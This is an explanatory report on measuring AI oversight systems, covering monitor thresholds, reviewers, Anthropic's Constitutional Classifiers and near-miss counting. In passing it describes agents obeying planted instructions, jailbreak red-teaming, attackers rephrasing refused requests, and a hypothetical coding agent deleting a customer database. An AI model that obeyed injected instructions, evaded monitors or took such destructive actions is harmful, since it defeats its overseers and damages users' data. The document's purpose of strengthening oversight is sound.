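Keeping to a false-alarm budget is also harder than setting one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), monitors use an agent's internal activity to predict whether it will obey a planted instruction it has come across. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set in advance for false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two others had thresholds set for false alarms in 10% of cases but gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%. The test was demanding, because each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task and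 a false alarm on any safe attempt counted. The number of harmful cases also fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Still, a good AUC didn't guarantee a usable threshold, because AUC covers the whole ROC curve and an operator with a tight budget can use only its far left edge.

The rule of three applies to false blocks as well as misses. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set any threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will be at most 5%. To hold the rate to Monitor A's 0.5%, it needs 598. With the minimum number of cases, the operator must set the threshold at the highest score any harmless case received, which may be too high to catch many harmful cases. The guarantee also assumes that live traffic resembles the sample.

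The budget has to cover the combined decision of all detectors, not each detector separately. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, finds that seven detectors with a 10% budget each would together send 47% of cases to review. An overall budget also doesn't protect individual groups, such as Monitor A's Swahili speakers, so the operator may need a separate limit for the worst-affected group.

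### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a third way to compare tests. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which calculates a test's net benefit and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something more informative than AUC and less unwieldy than a full analysis of costs and outcomes. Applied to an oversight system, the formula is

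net benefit = catches / all requests − (false blocks / all requests) × *F*/*M*.

The next table shows the result per million requests for two cost ratios.

| | A miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks | A miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor A | 85 | 89.5 |
| Monitor B | 68 | 95 |
| Block everything | −900 | about 0 |

Monitor A's net benefit of 85 means it is as useful as a monitor that caught 85 harmful requests and made no false blocks. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit is expected cost on a different scale, so using either one always leads to the same choice of monitor. In the left column, Monitor A's errors are as bad as 15 misses, and 100 − 15 = 85.

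Net benefit is still worth reporting because people can read it without knowing what a unit of cost means, and because it shows whether a monitor is better than none. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cost ratios, so readers who disagree about the costs can each look up the result for their own ratio.

### Fallback and escalation

So far, every flag has led to a refusal. If the system falls back to a weaker model instead, a false flag harms the user less, but a correct one may also prevent less harm. Suppose a needless fallback is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, and the weaker model still causes 20% of the harm the stronger model would have caused. If both monitors use fallbacks, Monitor B's 25,000 extra false flags are as bad as 2,500 needless refusals, and its 8 extra catches are equivalent to preventing 6.4 misses. The break-even ratio drops from 3,125 to about 390.

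An operator can use both responses, with a threshold for each. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, and the other figures stay the same, the cheapest policy is as follows:

- Allow the request if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 8,000.
- Fall back to the weaker model if the chance is between 1 in 8,000 and about 1 in 220.
- Refuse if the chance is higher.

Doctors use a similar scheme. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes one probability of disease above which doctors order further tests and a higher one above which they treat without further testing.

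Further tests correspond to escalation, where a flag triggers a second check that the user may never notice. Suppose Monitor B's flags go to a second classifier that confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The combined system catches 93% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.3% of harmless ones, which is better than Monitor A on both counts. It requires about 30,000 second checks. The second classifier may do worse than its usual error rates, though, because the harmless requests that reach it already looked suspicious.

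*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how much an audit depends on its first stage. A language model audited either all of the AI agents' actions or only those selected by a set of rules, called a gate.

| | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.2 | 47,800 |
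| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.3 | 14,600 |

The untuned gate catches fewer unsafe runs than auditing everything and flags more safe ones, so its only advantage is that it takes less compute. If 1% of runs were unsafe, auditing everything would catch about 9 more unsafe runs in every 10,000 runs than the tuned gate, but it would also raise about 580 more false flags and use more than three times as many tokens. Leaving the tokens aside, auditing everything is better if missing an unsafe run is worse than raising about 67 false flags.

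### A lower threshold or a better detector

A developer that reports a higher catch rate may have built a better classifier, or it may have lowered the old one's threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its ROC curve, so one error rate improves and the other gets worse. A better classifier has a higher curve and can improve both. To tell the difference, outsiders need both error rates, or the catch rates of the old and new systems at the same false-positive rate.

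Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, are the best-documented example. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In the headline figures, the second generation added about 1% to computation, down from about 23% for the first, and had better red-team results. Refusals on live traffic also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures count different things.

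| System | Refusal figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation prototype | about 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved first-generation version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations |
| First generation, as rebuilt for the later study | 0.073% | Share of live queries refused |
| Second generation | 0.05% | Share of live queries flagged during one month |

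The first two rows come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% figure for extra refusals comes from a later system, which blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Nobody has shown that a system with so few extra refusals would have withstood the same 3,000 hours of attacks.

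The other two rows come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the earlier figure counts conversations and the later one counts queries, and a conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal. The earlier figure is also imprecise, because 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation, though that comparison isn't exact either, because the two systems guarded different models at different times.

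Neither headline figure is a false-positive rate, although Anthropic's summary describes both as refusals "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused and don't report how many of the refused queries were harmless. At most 500 queries per million were wrongly refused, so if harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Precision can't be calculated from the 0.05% alone. At Monitor A's base rate and catch rate, 90 of the 500 refusals would be correct, a precision of 18%.

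The clearest evidence of a better detector comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get dangerous information. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so none could catch more attacks just by refusing more. The second-generation system combines a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, with a separate classifier, and it let fewer attacks succeed than either part alone. The researchers tuned the weights of the two parts on the same test data, but equal weights worked almost as well.

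The live red-team results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the rebuilt first generation and one in 198,000 attempts against the second. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the second test would still have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The rules also changed between the tests, with higher maximum rewards and some new target questions.

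Escalation accounts for most of the compute savings. The probe reuses calculations the model has already made, so it can check all traffic with almost no extra compute, and it sends only about 5.5% of that traffic to the separate classifier. The 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4 traffic, while the refusal figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two figures don't describe a single deployment. The model affects the first figure because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage when the model itself uses more compute.

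Changing the classifier's threshold cannot correct a fault elsewhere in the system. During the first-generation tests, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues initially mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

### Can the costs be compared?

Many people will object that nobody can say how many interrupted homework questions are as bad as helping someone make a weapon. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* uses the net benefit formula but acknowledges that the gains and losses in it are usually unknown and impossible to measure.

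An operator that refuses to compare the harm of a miss with the harm of a false block still has to run one monitor or the other. If it knows the error rates and keeps Monitor A, it is acting as if a miss were no worse than 3,125 false blocks. It doesn't need an exact ratio, only a view on whether the ratio is above or below 3,125. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) lists as an advantage of decision curves that they don't require outside data on costs and preferences. If everyone the operator consults gives a ratio between 100 and 2,000, Monitor A is the right choice despite their disagreement. If the answers range from 1,000 to 10,000, the disagreement affects the choice, and the operator should explain whose view it followed.

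People may find it easier to judge specific cases than to say how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* presents a way to derive thresholds from intuitions about cases. It notes that doctors often treat suspected malaria on fairly weak evidence but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. An operator could ask specialists whether they would block a request with a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. A specialist who finds blocking and allowing it equally good implicitly considers one miss as bad as 499 false blocks.

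The objection is stronger when it concerns fairness. False blocks harm users, while the victims of a miss may never have used the service. A single ratio for weighing misses against false blocks also ignores how the false blocks are distributed. If 25,000 false blocks are spread over 25,000 people, they may be a minor nuisance, but if they all fall on 500 biologists, those biologists lose a research tool.

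### When a miss could be catastrophic

If one miss could contribute to a pandemic, *M* seems almost unlimited, and the threshold drops to nearly zero. The system would then have to block everything.

But *M* is the expected harm from one miss, and most misses don't lead to a catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a scientific process in which every step has to succeed. They assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that an attacker gets detailed answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. In a 50-step process, the attacker's chance of success is still about 100,000 times lower than with an unguarded AI. The calculation is only illustrative, and it leaves out that real attackers can correct a mistake by asking again. It also shows that the harm from misses doesn't add up evenly, because the fiftieth answer to the same person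 may do far more harm than the first.

The expected harm from a miss is very uncertain, though. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as ten billion false blocks. If one miss in ten million leads to a catastrophe, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks and the operator should use Monitor A. If one in a million does, the ratio is 10,000 and Monitor B is better. If one in 10,000 does, the ratio is a million and blocking everything is best. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't settle the choice here, but it does show that the choice depends on that probability.

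Sometimes it is right to block everything, at least within one field. Anthropic came close to this at the launch of Fable 5, when it blocked almost all biology requests. An operator in that position should consider giving vetted users separate access, because no threshold will give legitimate researchers what they need.

### Attackers respond to the threshold

An ROC curve shows the effect of changing the threshold only if harmful requests stay the same, but attackers who get a refusal will often rephrase and try again. If half of the extra requests that Monitor B catches come back in a form it misses, Monitor B prevents only 4 more misses than Monitor A, and the break-even ratio doubles to 6,250. The operator therefore has to measure the catch rate again on new attacks after changing the threshold.

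A lower threshold can also have a benefit that the catch rate doesn't measure, since attackers who have to disguise their requests more heavily may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two kinds of jailbreak that had got past the first-generation classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. However, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

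Some attackers will give up or go elsewhere, which can mislead an operator that follows the expected-cost rule mechanically. If Monitor B drives away nine in ten attackers, the base rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level and the break-even ratio rises to 31,250. The operator might conclude that Monitor B is no longer worth its false blocks and return to Monitor A, after which the attackers could come back. It should instead judge Monitor B against the traffic it would expect under Monitor A, even though it can only estimate that traffic.

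### False blocks can cause harm too

A false block on a security engineer may leave a flaw open for an attacker to use. In that case, both misses and false blocks reduce safety, so the operator isn't only trading safety against convenience.

The expected-cost rule can take this into account if *F* includes the harm. Suppose 1,000 of Monitor B's 25,000 extra false blocks stop someone from fixing a security flaw, and one in 500 of these leads to a breach as bad as a miss. That adds 2 breaches, so Monitor B prevents a net 6 serious harms instead of 8, and the break-even ratio rises to about 4,170. If one in 100 leads to a breach, Monitor B causes 10 serious harms and prevents 8, which makes it worse than Monitor A even if the other 24,000 false blocks do no harm.

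Very few operators know these probabilities, and some blocked engineers will use another model. Operators can still reduce false blocks by raising the blocking threshold for requests that mostly come from defenders, or by exempting users whose work they have verified. Either change will cause more misses, since attackers will try to pass as defenders.

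## How much do human reviewers add or lose?

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful items and sends each flag to a person, and the system stops an item only if that person confirms the flag. Reviewers reach 80% of the flagged harmful items before the harm occurs, and they judge 85% of those correctly. The share of harmful items that the system stops is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 61%.

The monitor's own catch rate is still 90%, but the system as a whole misses 39% of harmful items. If 5% of the reviewer's correct decisions don't take effect, for example because a stop command fails, the share of harmful items the system stops drops from 61% to 58%.

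By this calculation, reviewing 95% of flags in time would raise the 61% to 73%, while a perfect monitor would raise it only to 68%. Each percentage has to count only items that passed the previous link, so multiplying figures from separate tests can give a wrong result if the tests used different kinds of items.

Reviewers who see only flagged items can't catch anything the monitor missed, but they can clear harmless flags. If Monitor A blocked automatically, it would catch 90 of 100 harmful requests and cause about 5,000 false blocks. Suppose instead that reviewers decide at the rates above and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless flags they read, and that requests nobody reads in time go through. The system would then stop about 61 harmful requests and wrongly block about 200 harmless ones. Compared with automatic blocking, the reviewers cause 29 more misses and prevent 4,800 false blocks,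 which is worthwhile only if a miss is no worse than about 167 false blocks.

If the system holds every flagged item until a reviewer decides, no review comes too late, and the share of harmful items stopped rises to 76.5%. However, harmless items that were flagged also have to wait.

### What to measure at each link

An operator needs several measures to find out where harmful items get through.

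- Review coverage is the share of flagged items that a person examines.
- Timely review is the share of harmful flagged items on which someone decides before the harm occurs. An average decision time can't replace it. Reviewers who take ten minutes on average will be too late for any attack that takes two.
- Reviewer catch rate is the share of harmful items that reviewers judge harmful, out of those they read. It needs a companion figure, the share of harmless items they wrongly confirm.
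- Agreement is how often two reviewers who work separately reach the same verdict on the same item.
- Override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reverse.
- Alerts per reviewer is the number each person receives in a shift, which determines how many minutes each alert can get.

Agreement between reviewers needs to be corrected for chance. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a food-ordering agent, two people checked the same 80 conversations and gave the same verdict on 72, or 90%. But both passed most conversations, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (90 − 74) / (100 − 74), or about 0.61. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove that the reviewers are right, since both may overlook the same thing.

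Developers don't always publish figures for these links. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents, described earlier, produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which a small team could read carefully in full. The count measures the reviewers' workload but not how quickly they decided or how often they were right.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They say the conditions for success are still poorly understood, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

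An operator can check the whole chain by sending seeded tests through it and counting how many the system stops. If it stops 61 of 100, the plausible range for its true stop rate is about 51% to 71%. The measures for each link then show what happened to the other 39.

### What a low override rate means

If reviewers reverse only 5% of the system's recommendations, the recommendations may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving them without much thought. The next table compares two review desks with the same override rate, each with 1,000 alerts that recommend a block.

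| | Desk 1 | Desk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 950 | 600 |
| Wrong alerts | 50 | 400 |
| Correct alerts reversed | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong alerts reversed | 48 | 20 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts that reviewers confirm | 2 | 380 |

Reviewers at Desk 1 find 96% of the wrong alerts. Those at Desk 2 reverse 5% of the correct alerts and 5% of the wrong ones, so their reversals are no better than chance. Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's recommendations automation bias. Gaube and colleagues describe the aim as appropriate reliance, which means overriding the system when it is wrong and trusting it when it is right. An operator should therefore report the reversal rates for correct and wrong alerts separately.

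To measure what reviewers add or lose, an evaluation has to know which alerts were wrong. It can plant alerts on items known to be harmless and count how many the reviewers clear. It can also give a sample to experienced reviewers who don't see the system's recommendation. If people reverse far more recommendations when they have to reach their own verdict first, the usual reversal rate reflects deference to the system. Decision times also help, because a reviewer who decides in four seconds can't have read a long agent transcript.

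The planted test cases have to match the kind of recommendation reviewers are given. If reviewers approve actions that an agent proposes, careless approval causes misses instead of false blocks, so the operator should plant harmful proposals.

A monitor's precision provides another check on the override rate. Only 1.8% of Monitor A's flags are correct, so attentive reviewers should reverse about 98% of them, and an override rate of 5% would be alarming. But a high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are attentive, since a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 98% of the time and catch nothing.

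### People miss rare targets more often

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

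In an oversight system, the relevant rate is the share of harmful items in the reviewers' queue, which is the monitor's precision. If reviewers miss 5% of harmful items in a training set that is half harmful, and the fourfold increase applies, they will miss about 20% in a queue with Monitor A's precision. The increase may not be exactly fourfold for reviewers of AI agents, because they mostly read text and these experiments used pictures. But the training set is still likely to understate how often they miss harmful items in the queue.

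Particular types of target can also be rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a screening game, who looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If five of Monitor A's 5,090 flags concern one unusual type of attack, that type makes up 0.1% of the queue. Reviewers' average catch rate would mostly reflect the common types.

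Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces both correct detections and false alarms, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some people get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. The remedy depends on the cause, since letting reviewers undo their last decision might correct a hasty keypress but won't help someone who never noticed the target.

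Attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen each case. Inserting known targets is therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for making them more alert.

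Double review also has a downside when staff are limited. If two people each catch 85% of the harmful items they read, and their errors are independent, together they will catch 98%. With enough staff to read everything twice, the system in the opening example would stop 70% of harmful items instead of 61%. With the same staff, timely review would fall from 80% to 40%, and the system would stop only 35%.

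### The Epic sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) misreports this as classifying 63% of patients correctly.

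MedCity News also reports that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two emergency departments, cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, staff would get about eight alerts for each case the model caught, and no alert for two-thirds of cases. Wong told MedCity News that the alerts were frequent but added little to what clinicians were already doing.

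Part of the gap with Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across validations.

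Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It did better than the original at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%, and the typical correct alert came between about 2 and 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases.

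Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay counted. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The 60% catch rate also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model can't score people reliably that early without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model helps none of them, it catches about 42% of that hospital's cases (0.70 × 0.60).

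Using reviewers' decisions as the correct answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. The alert would then look correct because the doctor had responded to it. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely. An AI operator has the same problem if it counts doubtful flags as true positives because its reviewers confirmed them.

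The 2026 study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives. It also doesn't show that staff ignored the alerts, although the high number of false ones makes that a reasonable worry.

### When the right decision has no effect: Discord's bans

In 2026, a software bug led the chat platform Discord to ban more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images, including grids such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord said that its systems compare uploads with known harmful material. Because similar images can produce false matches, an employee reviews flagged content before the company acts. The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review.

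The bug banned the account instead, and kept the ban in place after staff had "reviewed and cleared" the account. According to Discord, the reviewers had made the right decision, but the software did not carry it out. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban.

The bans lasted from May until early July. Discord's support team counted about 8,200 accounts up to the last week, plus 200 over the final weekend. Its chief technology officer gave a total of about 8,200, and *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports the same figure. Discord says it has restored all the accounts, but Windows Central points out that a community note on the company's post disputes this.

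If Discord had measured only its reviewers' accuracy, these cases would have counted as successes. Coverage and agreement could have looked perfect too. The missing measure was the share of decisions that took effect. An operator can check this by comparing each verdict with the account's status an hour later. At Discord, a daily list of accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned would have grown for about two months, when it should have been empty. The company acknowledged that it should have caught the problem sooner.

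Discord wrongly banned only about 0.004% of its more than 200 million monthly users, so the bans would hardly have changed a platform-wide error rate. The same fault in an AI system could cause misses. If a reviewer correctly orders an agent to stop but the order never reaches it, the harm still happens, and the review log records a catch.

### How false alarms cause misses

A false alarm takes up time that a reviewer could have spent on a harmful item. Suppose reviewers can read 6,000 flags. Monitor A raises 5,090 flags, 90 of them on harmful requests, so reviewers can read them all. If they judge 85% of the harmful ones correctly, they stop about 77. Monitor B, the more sensitive monitor from the discussion of thresholds, raises about 30,100 flags, 98 of them on harmful requests. Reviewers who pick flags at random will read a fifth of them, including about 20 harmful ones, and will stop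 about 17. About 83 of the 100 harmful requests therefore get through with Monitor B, compared with 23 with Monitor A, even though Monitor B flags more of them.

The rare-target effect could make the result worse. Harmful requests make up 1.8% of Monitor A's flags but only 0.3% of Monitor B's, so reviewers may also recognise a smaller share of the harmful requests they read from Monitor B. If their catch rate dropped from 85% to 70%, they would stop about 14 harmful requests.

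Even when reviewers can keep up on average, false alarms make them slower to reach the harmful items. Suppose that one reviewer takes two minutes per alert on average, and that both the arrival of alerts and the length of reviews vary at random. In a standard queueing model, the average time from alert to decision is

review time / (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use).

At 27 alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average time from flag to decision is 20 minutes. Another 1.5 false alarms an hour would keep the reviewer busy 95% of the time and double the average to 40 minutes. If harm follows 30 minutes after each harmful flag, the share of decisions made in time falls from 78% to 53%. With the other rates from the opening example, the system would stop 40% of harmful items instead of 59%, even though the monitor's catch rate and the reviewer's judgement are unchanged.

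Reading the most suspicious alerts first can prevent much of this loss. If Monitor B is Monitor A with a lower threshold, Monitor A's 5,090 flags are at the top of Monitor B's queue, and reviewers with time for 6,000 will still read them all. If Monitor B is a different classifier, reviewers will do well only if its scores put most of the harmful requests near the top.

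## What is a near miss, and what does it show?

A near miss occurs when a monitor lets a harmful action through, but another safeguard or luck prevents the harm. It won't appear in a count of harm done, but it shows the operator one way the monitor can fail. Safety engineers call any safeguard between a fault and harm a barrier.

### Which barriers failed and which remained

Suppose a coding agent might try to delete a company's customer database. Three barriers protect the data: a classifier checks each command, the agent's account has no permission to delete the database, and the company keeps a backup.

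| What happens | Barriers that failed | Barriers left | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the command and the classifier blocks it | None | All three | Routine catch |
| The classifier allows the command, but the account lacks permission | Classifier | Permissions, backup | Near miss |
| Someone gives the account permission by mistake, but no agent issues the command | Permissions | Classifier, backup | Hazard |
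| The agent deletes the database, and the company restores it a day later | Classifier, permissions | Backup | Harmful incident |

The last event is a harmful incident because customers lost a day's service, but it is also a near miss for the permanent loss of their data. An operator therefore has to say which harm it means when it calls an event a near miss. It also has to list its barriers in advance. If it counts the agent's training as a barrier, the first event becomes a near miss too, since a well-trained agent would not have issued the command.

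Luck does not count as a barrier. If the classifier and the permissions had failed, the company had no backup, and the data had survived only because the agent mistyped the database's name, no barriers would have been left. That would be the most serious near miss possible, even though it did no damage.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define incidents by harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm and near misses, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

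*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a definition tied to safety cases. A developer would have to report any event that weakens a claim in its argument that a model poses no national security risk. One missed deletion command would contradict a claim that the classifier blocks every deletion, but would hardly affect a claim that it blocks 90% of them. The drawback is that a developer could reduce what it has to report by making weaker claims.

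Anyone counting near misses still has to decide how close to harm an event must come. The escalation procedure that Gomez and colleagues tested checks whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. The procedure raised an alert for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the harm was low but could have been severe if someone had exploited the flaw. The researchers also label an alleged plot involving the poison ricin a near miss, but the procedure took no action on it.

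### Turning events into expected harm

In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the problem in time, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was undamaged. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence at Three Mile Island, which was running at nearly full power, melted part of the core. The operators there had not received the warning from Davis-Besse.

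After that accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to find such precursors and estimate how close each had come to core damage. Analysts treat the barriers that failed as certain to fail. They give every other barrier its usual chance of failing, even though it held, and calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000.

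If barriers fail independently, the calculation for an oversight system is

expected harms = the sum, over all near misses, of the product of the remaining barriers' failure rates.

Suppose an operator records 45 near misses in a year. Forty had two barriers left and five had one left, and each barrier fails 10% of the time. The expected number of harms is 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the forty and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the five. The five carry more expected harm in total because an event with one barrier left is ten times as likely to end in harm as an event with two.

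The total of 0.9 means the operator should expect about one harm from a similar set of events. The operator still had a 40% chance of a year without harm (0.99⁴⁰ × 0.9⁵), so a clean record is weak evidence that the system is safe. If some events could have done much more damage than others, the operator can multiply each event's probability of harm by the weight of its severity band.

The ranking also depends on the 10% failure rate, which has to come from seeded tests or similar evidence. If each barrier instead fails 20% of the time, the forty amount to 1.6 expected harms and the five to 1.0, so the forty matter more. The two groups have equal expected harm at a failure rate of 12.5%, and few operators know their barriers' failure rates well enough to tell 10% from 12.5%.

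### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the failure of one barrier doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. That assumption is wrong when a single event can disable several barriers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a flood can disable both a pump and its backup if they are in the same basement.

AI barriers often share a weakness. Two classifiers may have learned from the same examples, or a reviewer may rely on a summary written by the monitor that made the original mistake. Suppose one of the two remaining barriers fails 10% of the time, and when it does, the other fails 30% of the time. The forty near misses then amount to 40 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.2 expected harms instead of 0.4. If the second barrier always fails when the first does, the expected harms rise to 4, and the second barrier adds no protection.

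Near misses have already got past at least one barrier, so they may be harder than the average item for the next barrier to stop. The operator should therefore measure each barrier's failure rate on items that got past the earlier ones, as with the steps in a review process.

### What chemical plants and airlines record

In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The company had relied heavily on injury rates to judge safety, but these mostly reflected accidents such as falls and were a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The American Petroleum Institute later published a standard that sorts process-safety events into four tiers, and these tiers have rough equivalents in AI oversight.

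| Tier | At a plant | For an AI oversight system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with serious consequences | A harmful miss in a high severity band |
| 2 | A smaller release | A harmful miss in a lower band |
| 3 | A safety device had to act, or the plant exceeded its safe limits | An action that only the last barrier stopped |
| 4 | Overdue inspections and repairs | Overdue seeded tests, unread alerts and known flaws that nobody has fixed |

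Tier 3 includes cases in which a safety device worked as designed, because the plant should rarely need it. Tier 4 covers hazards, so it provides information even in a year without events. Companies publish Tiers 1 and 2. They mostly use Tiers 3 and 4 internally, and the measures in those tiers differ too much from site to site for a fair comparison.

Most plant measures come from equipment and maintenance records, but many near misses are known only to the person who made the mistake. US aviation has collected reports of such mistakes since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send the reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. Having NASA collect the reports helps because it has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally won't fine reporters or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation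 if they report it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

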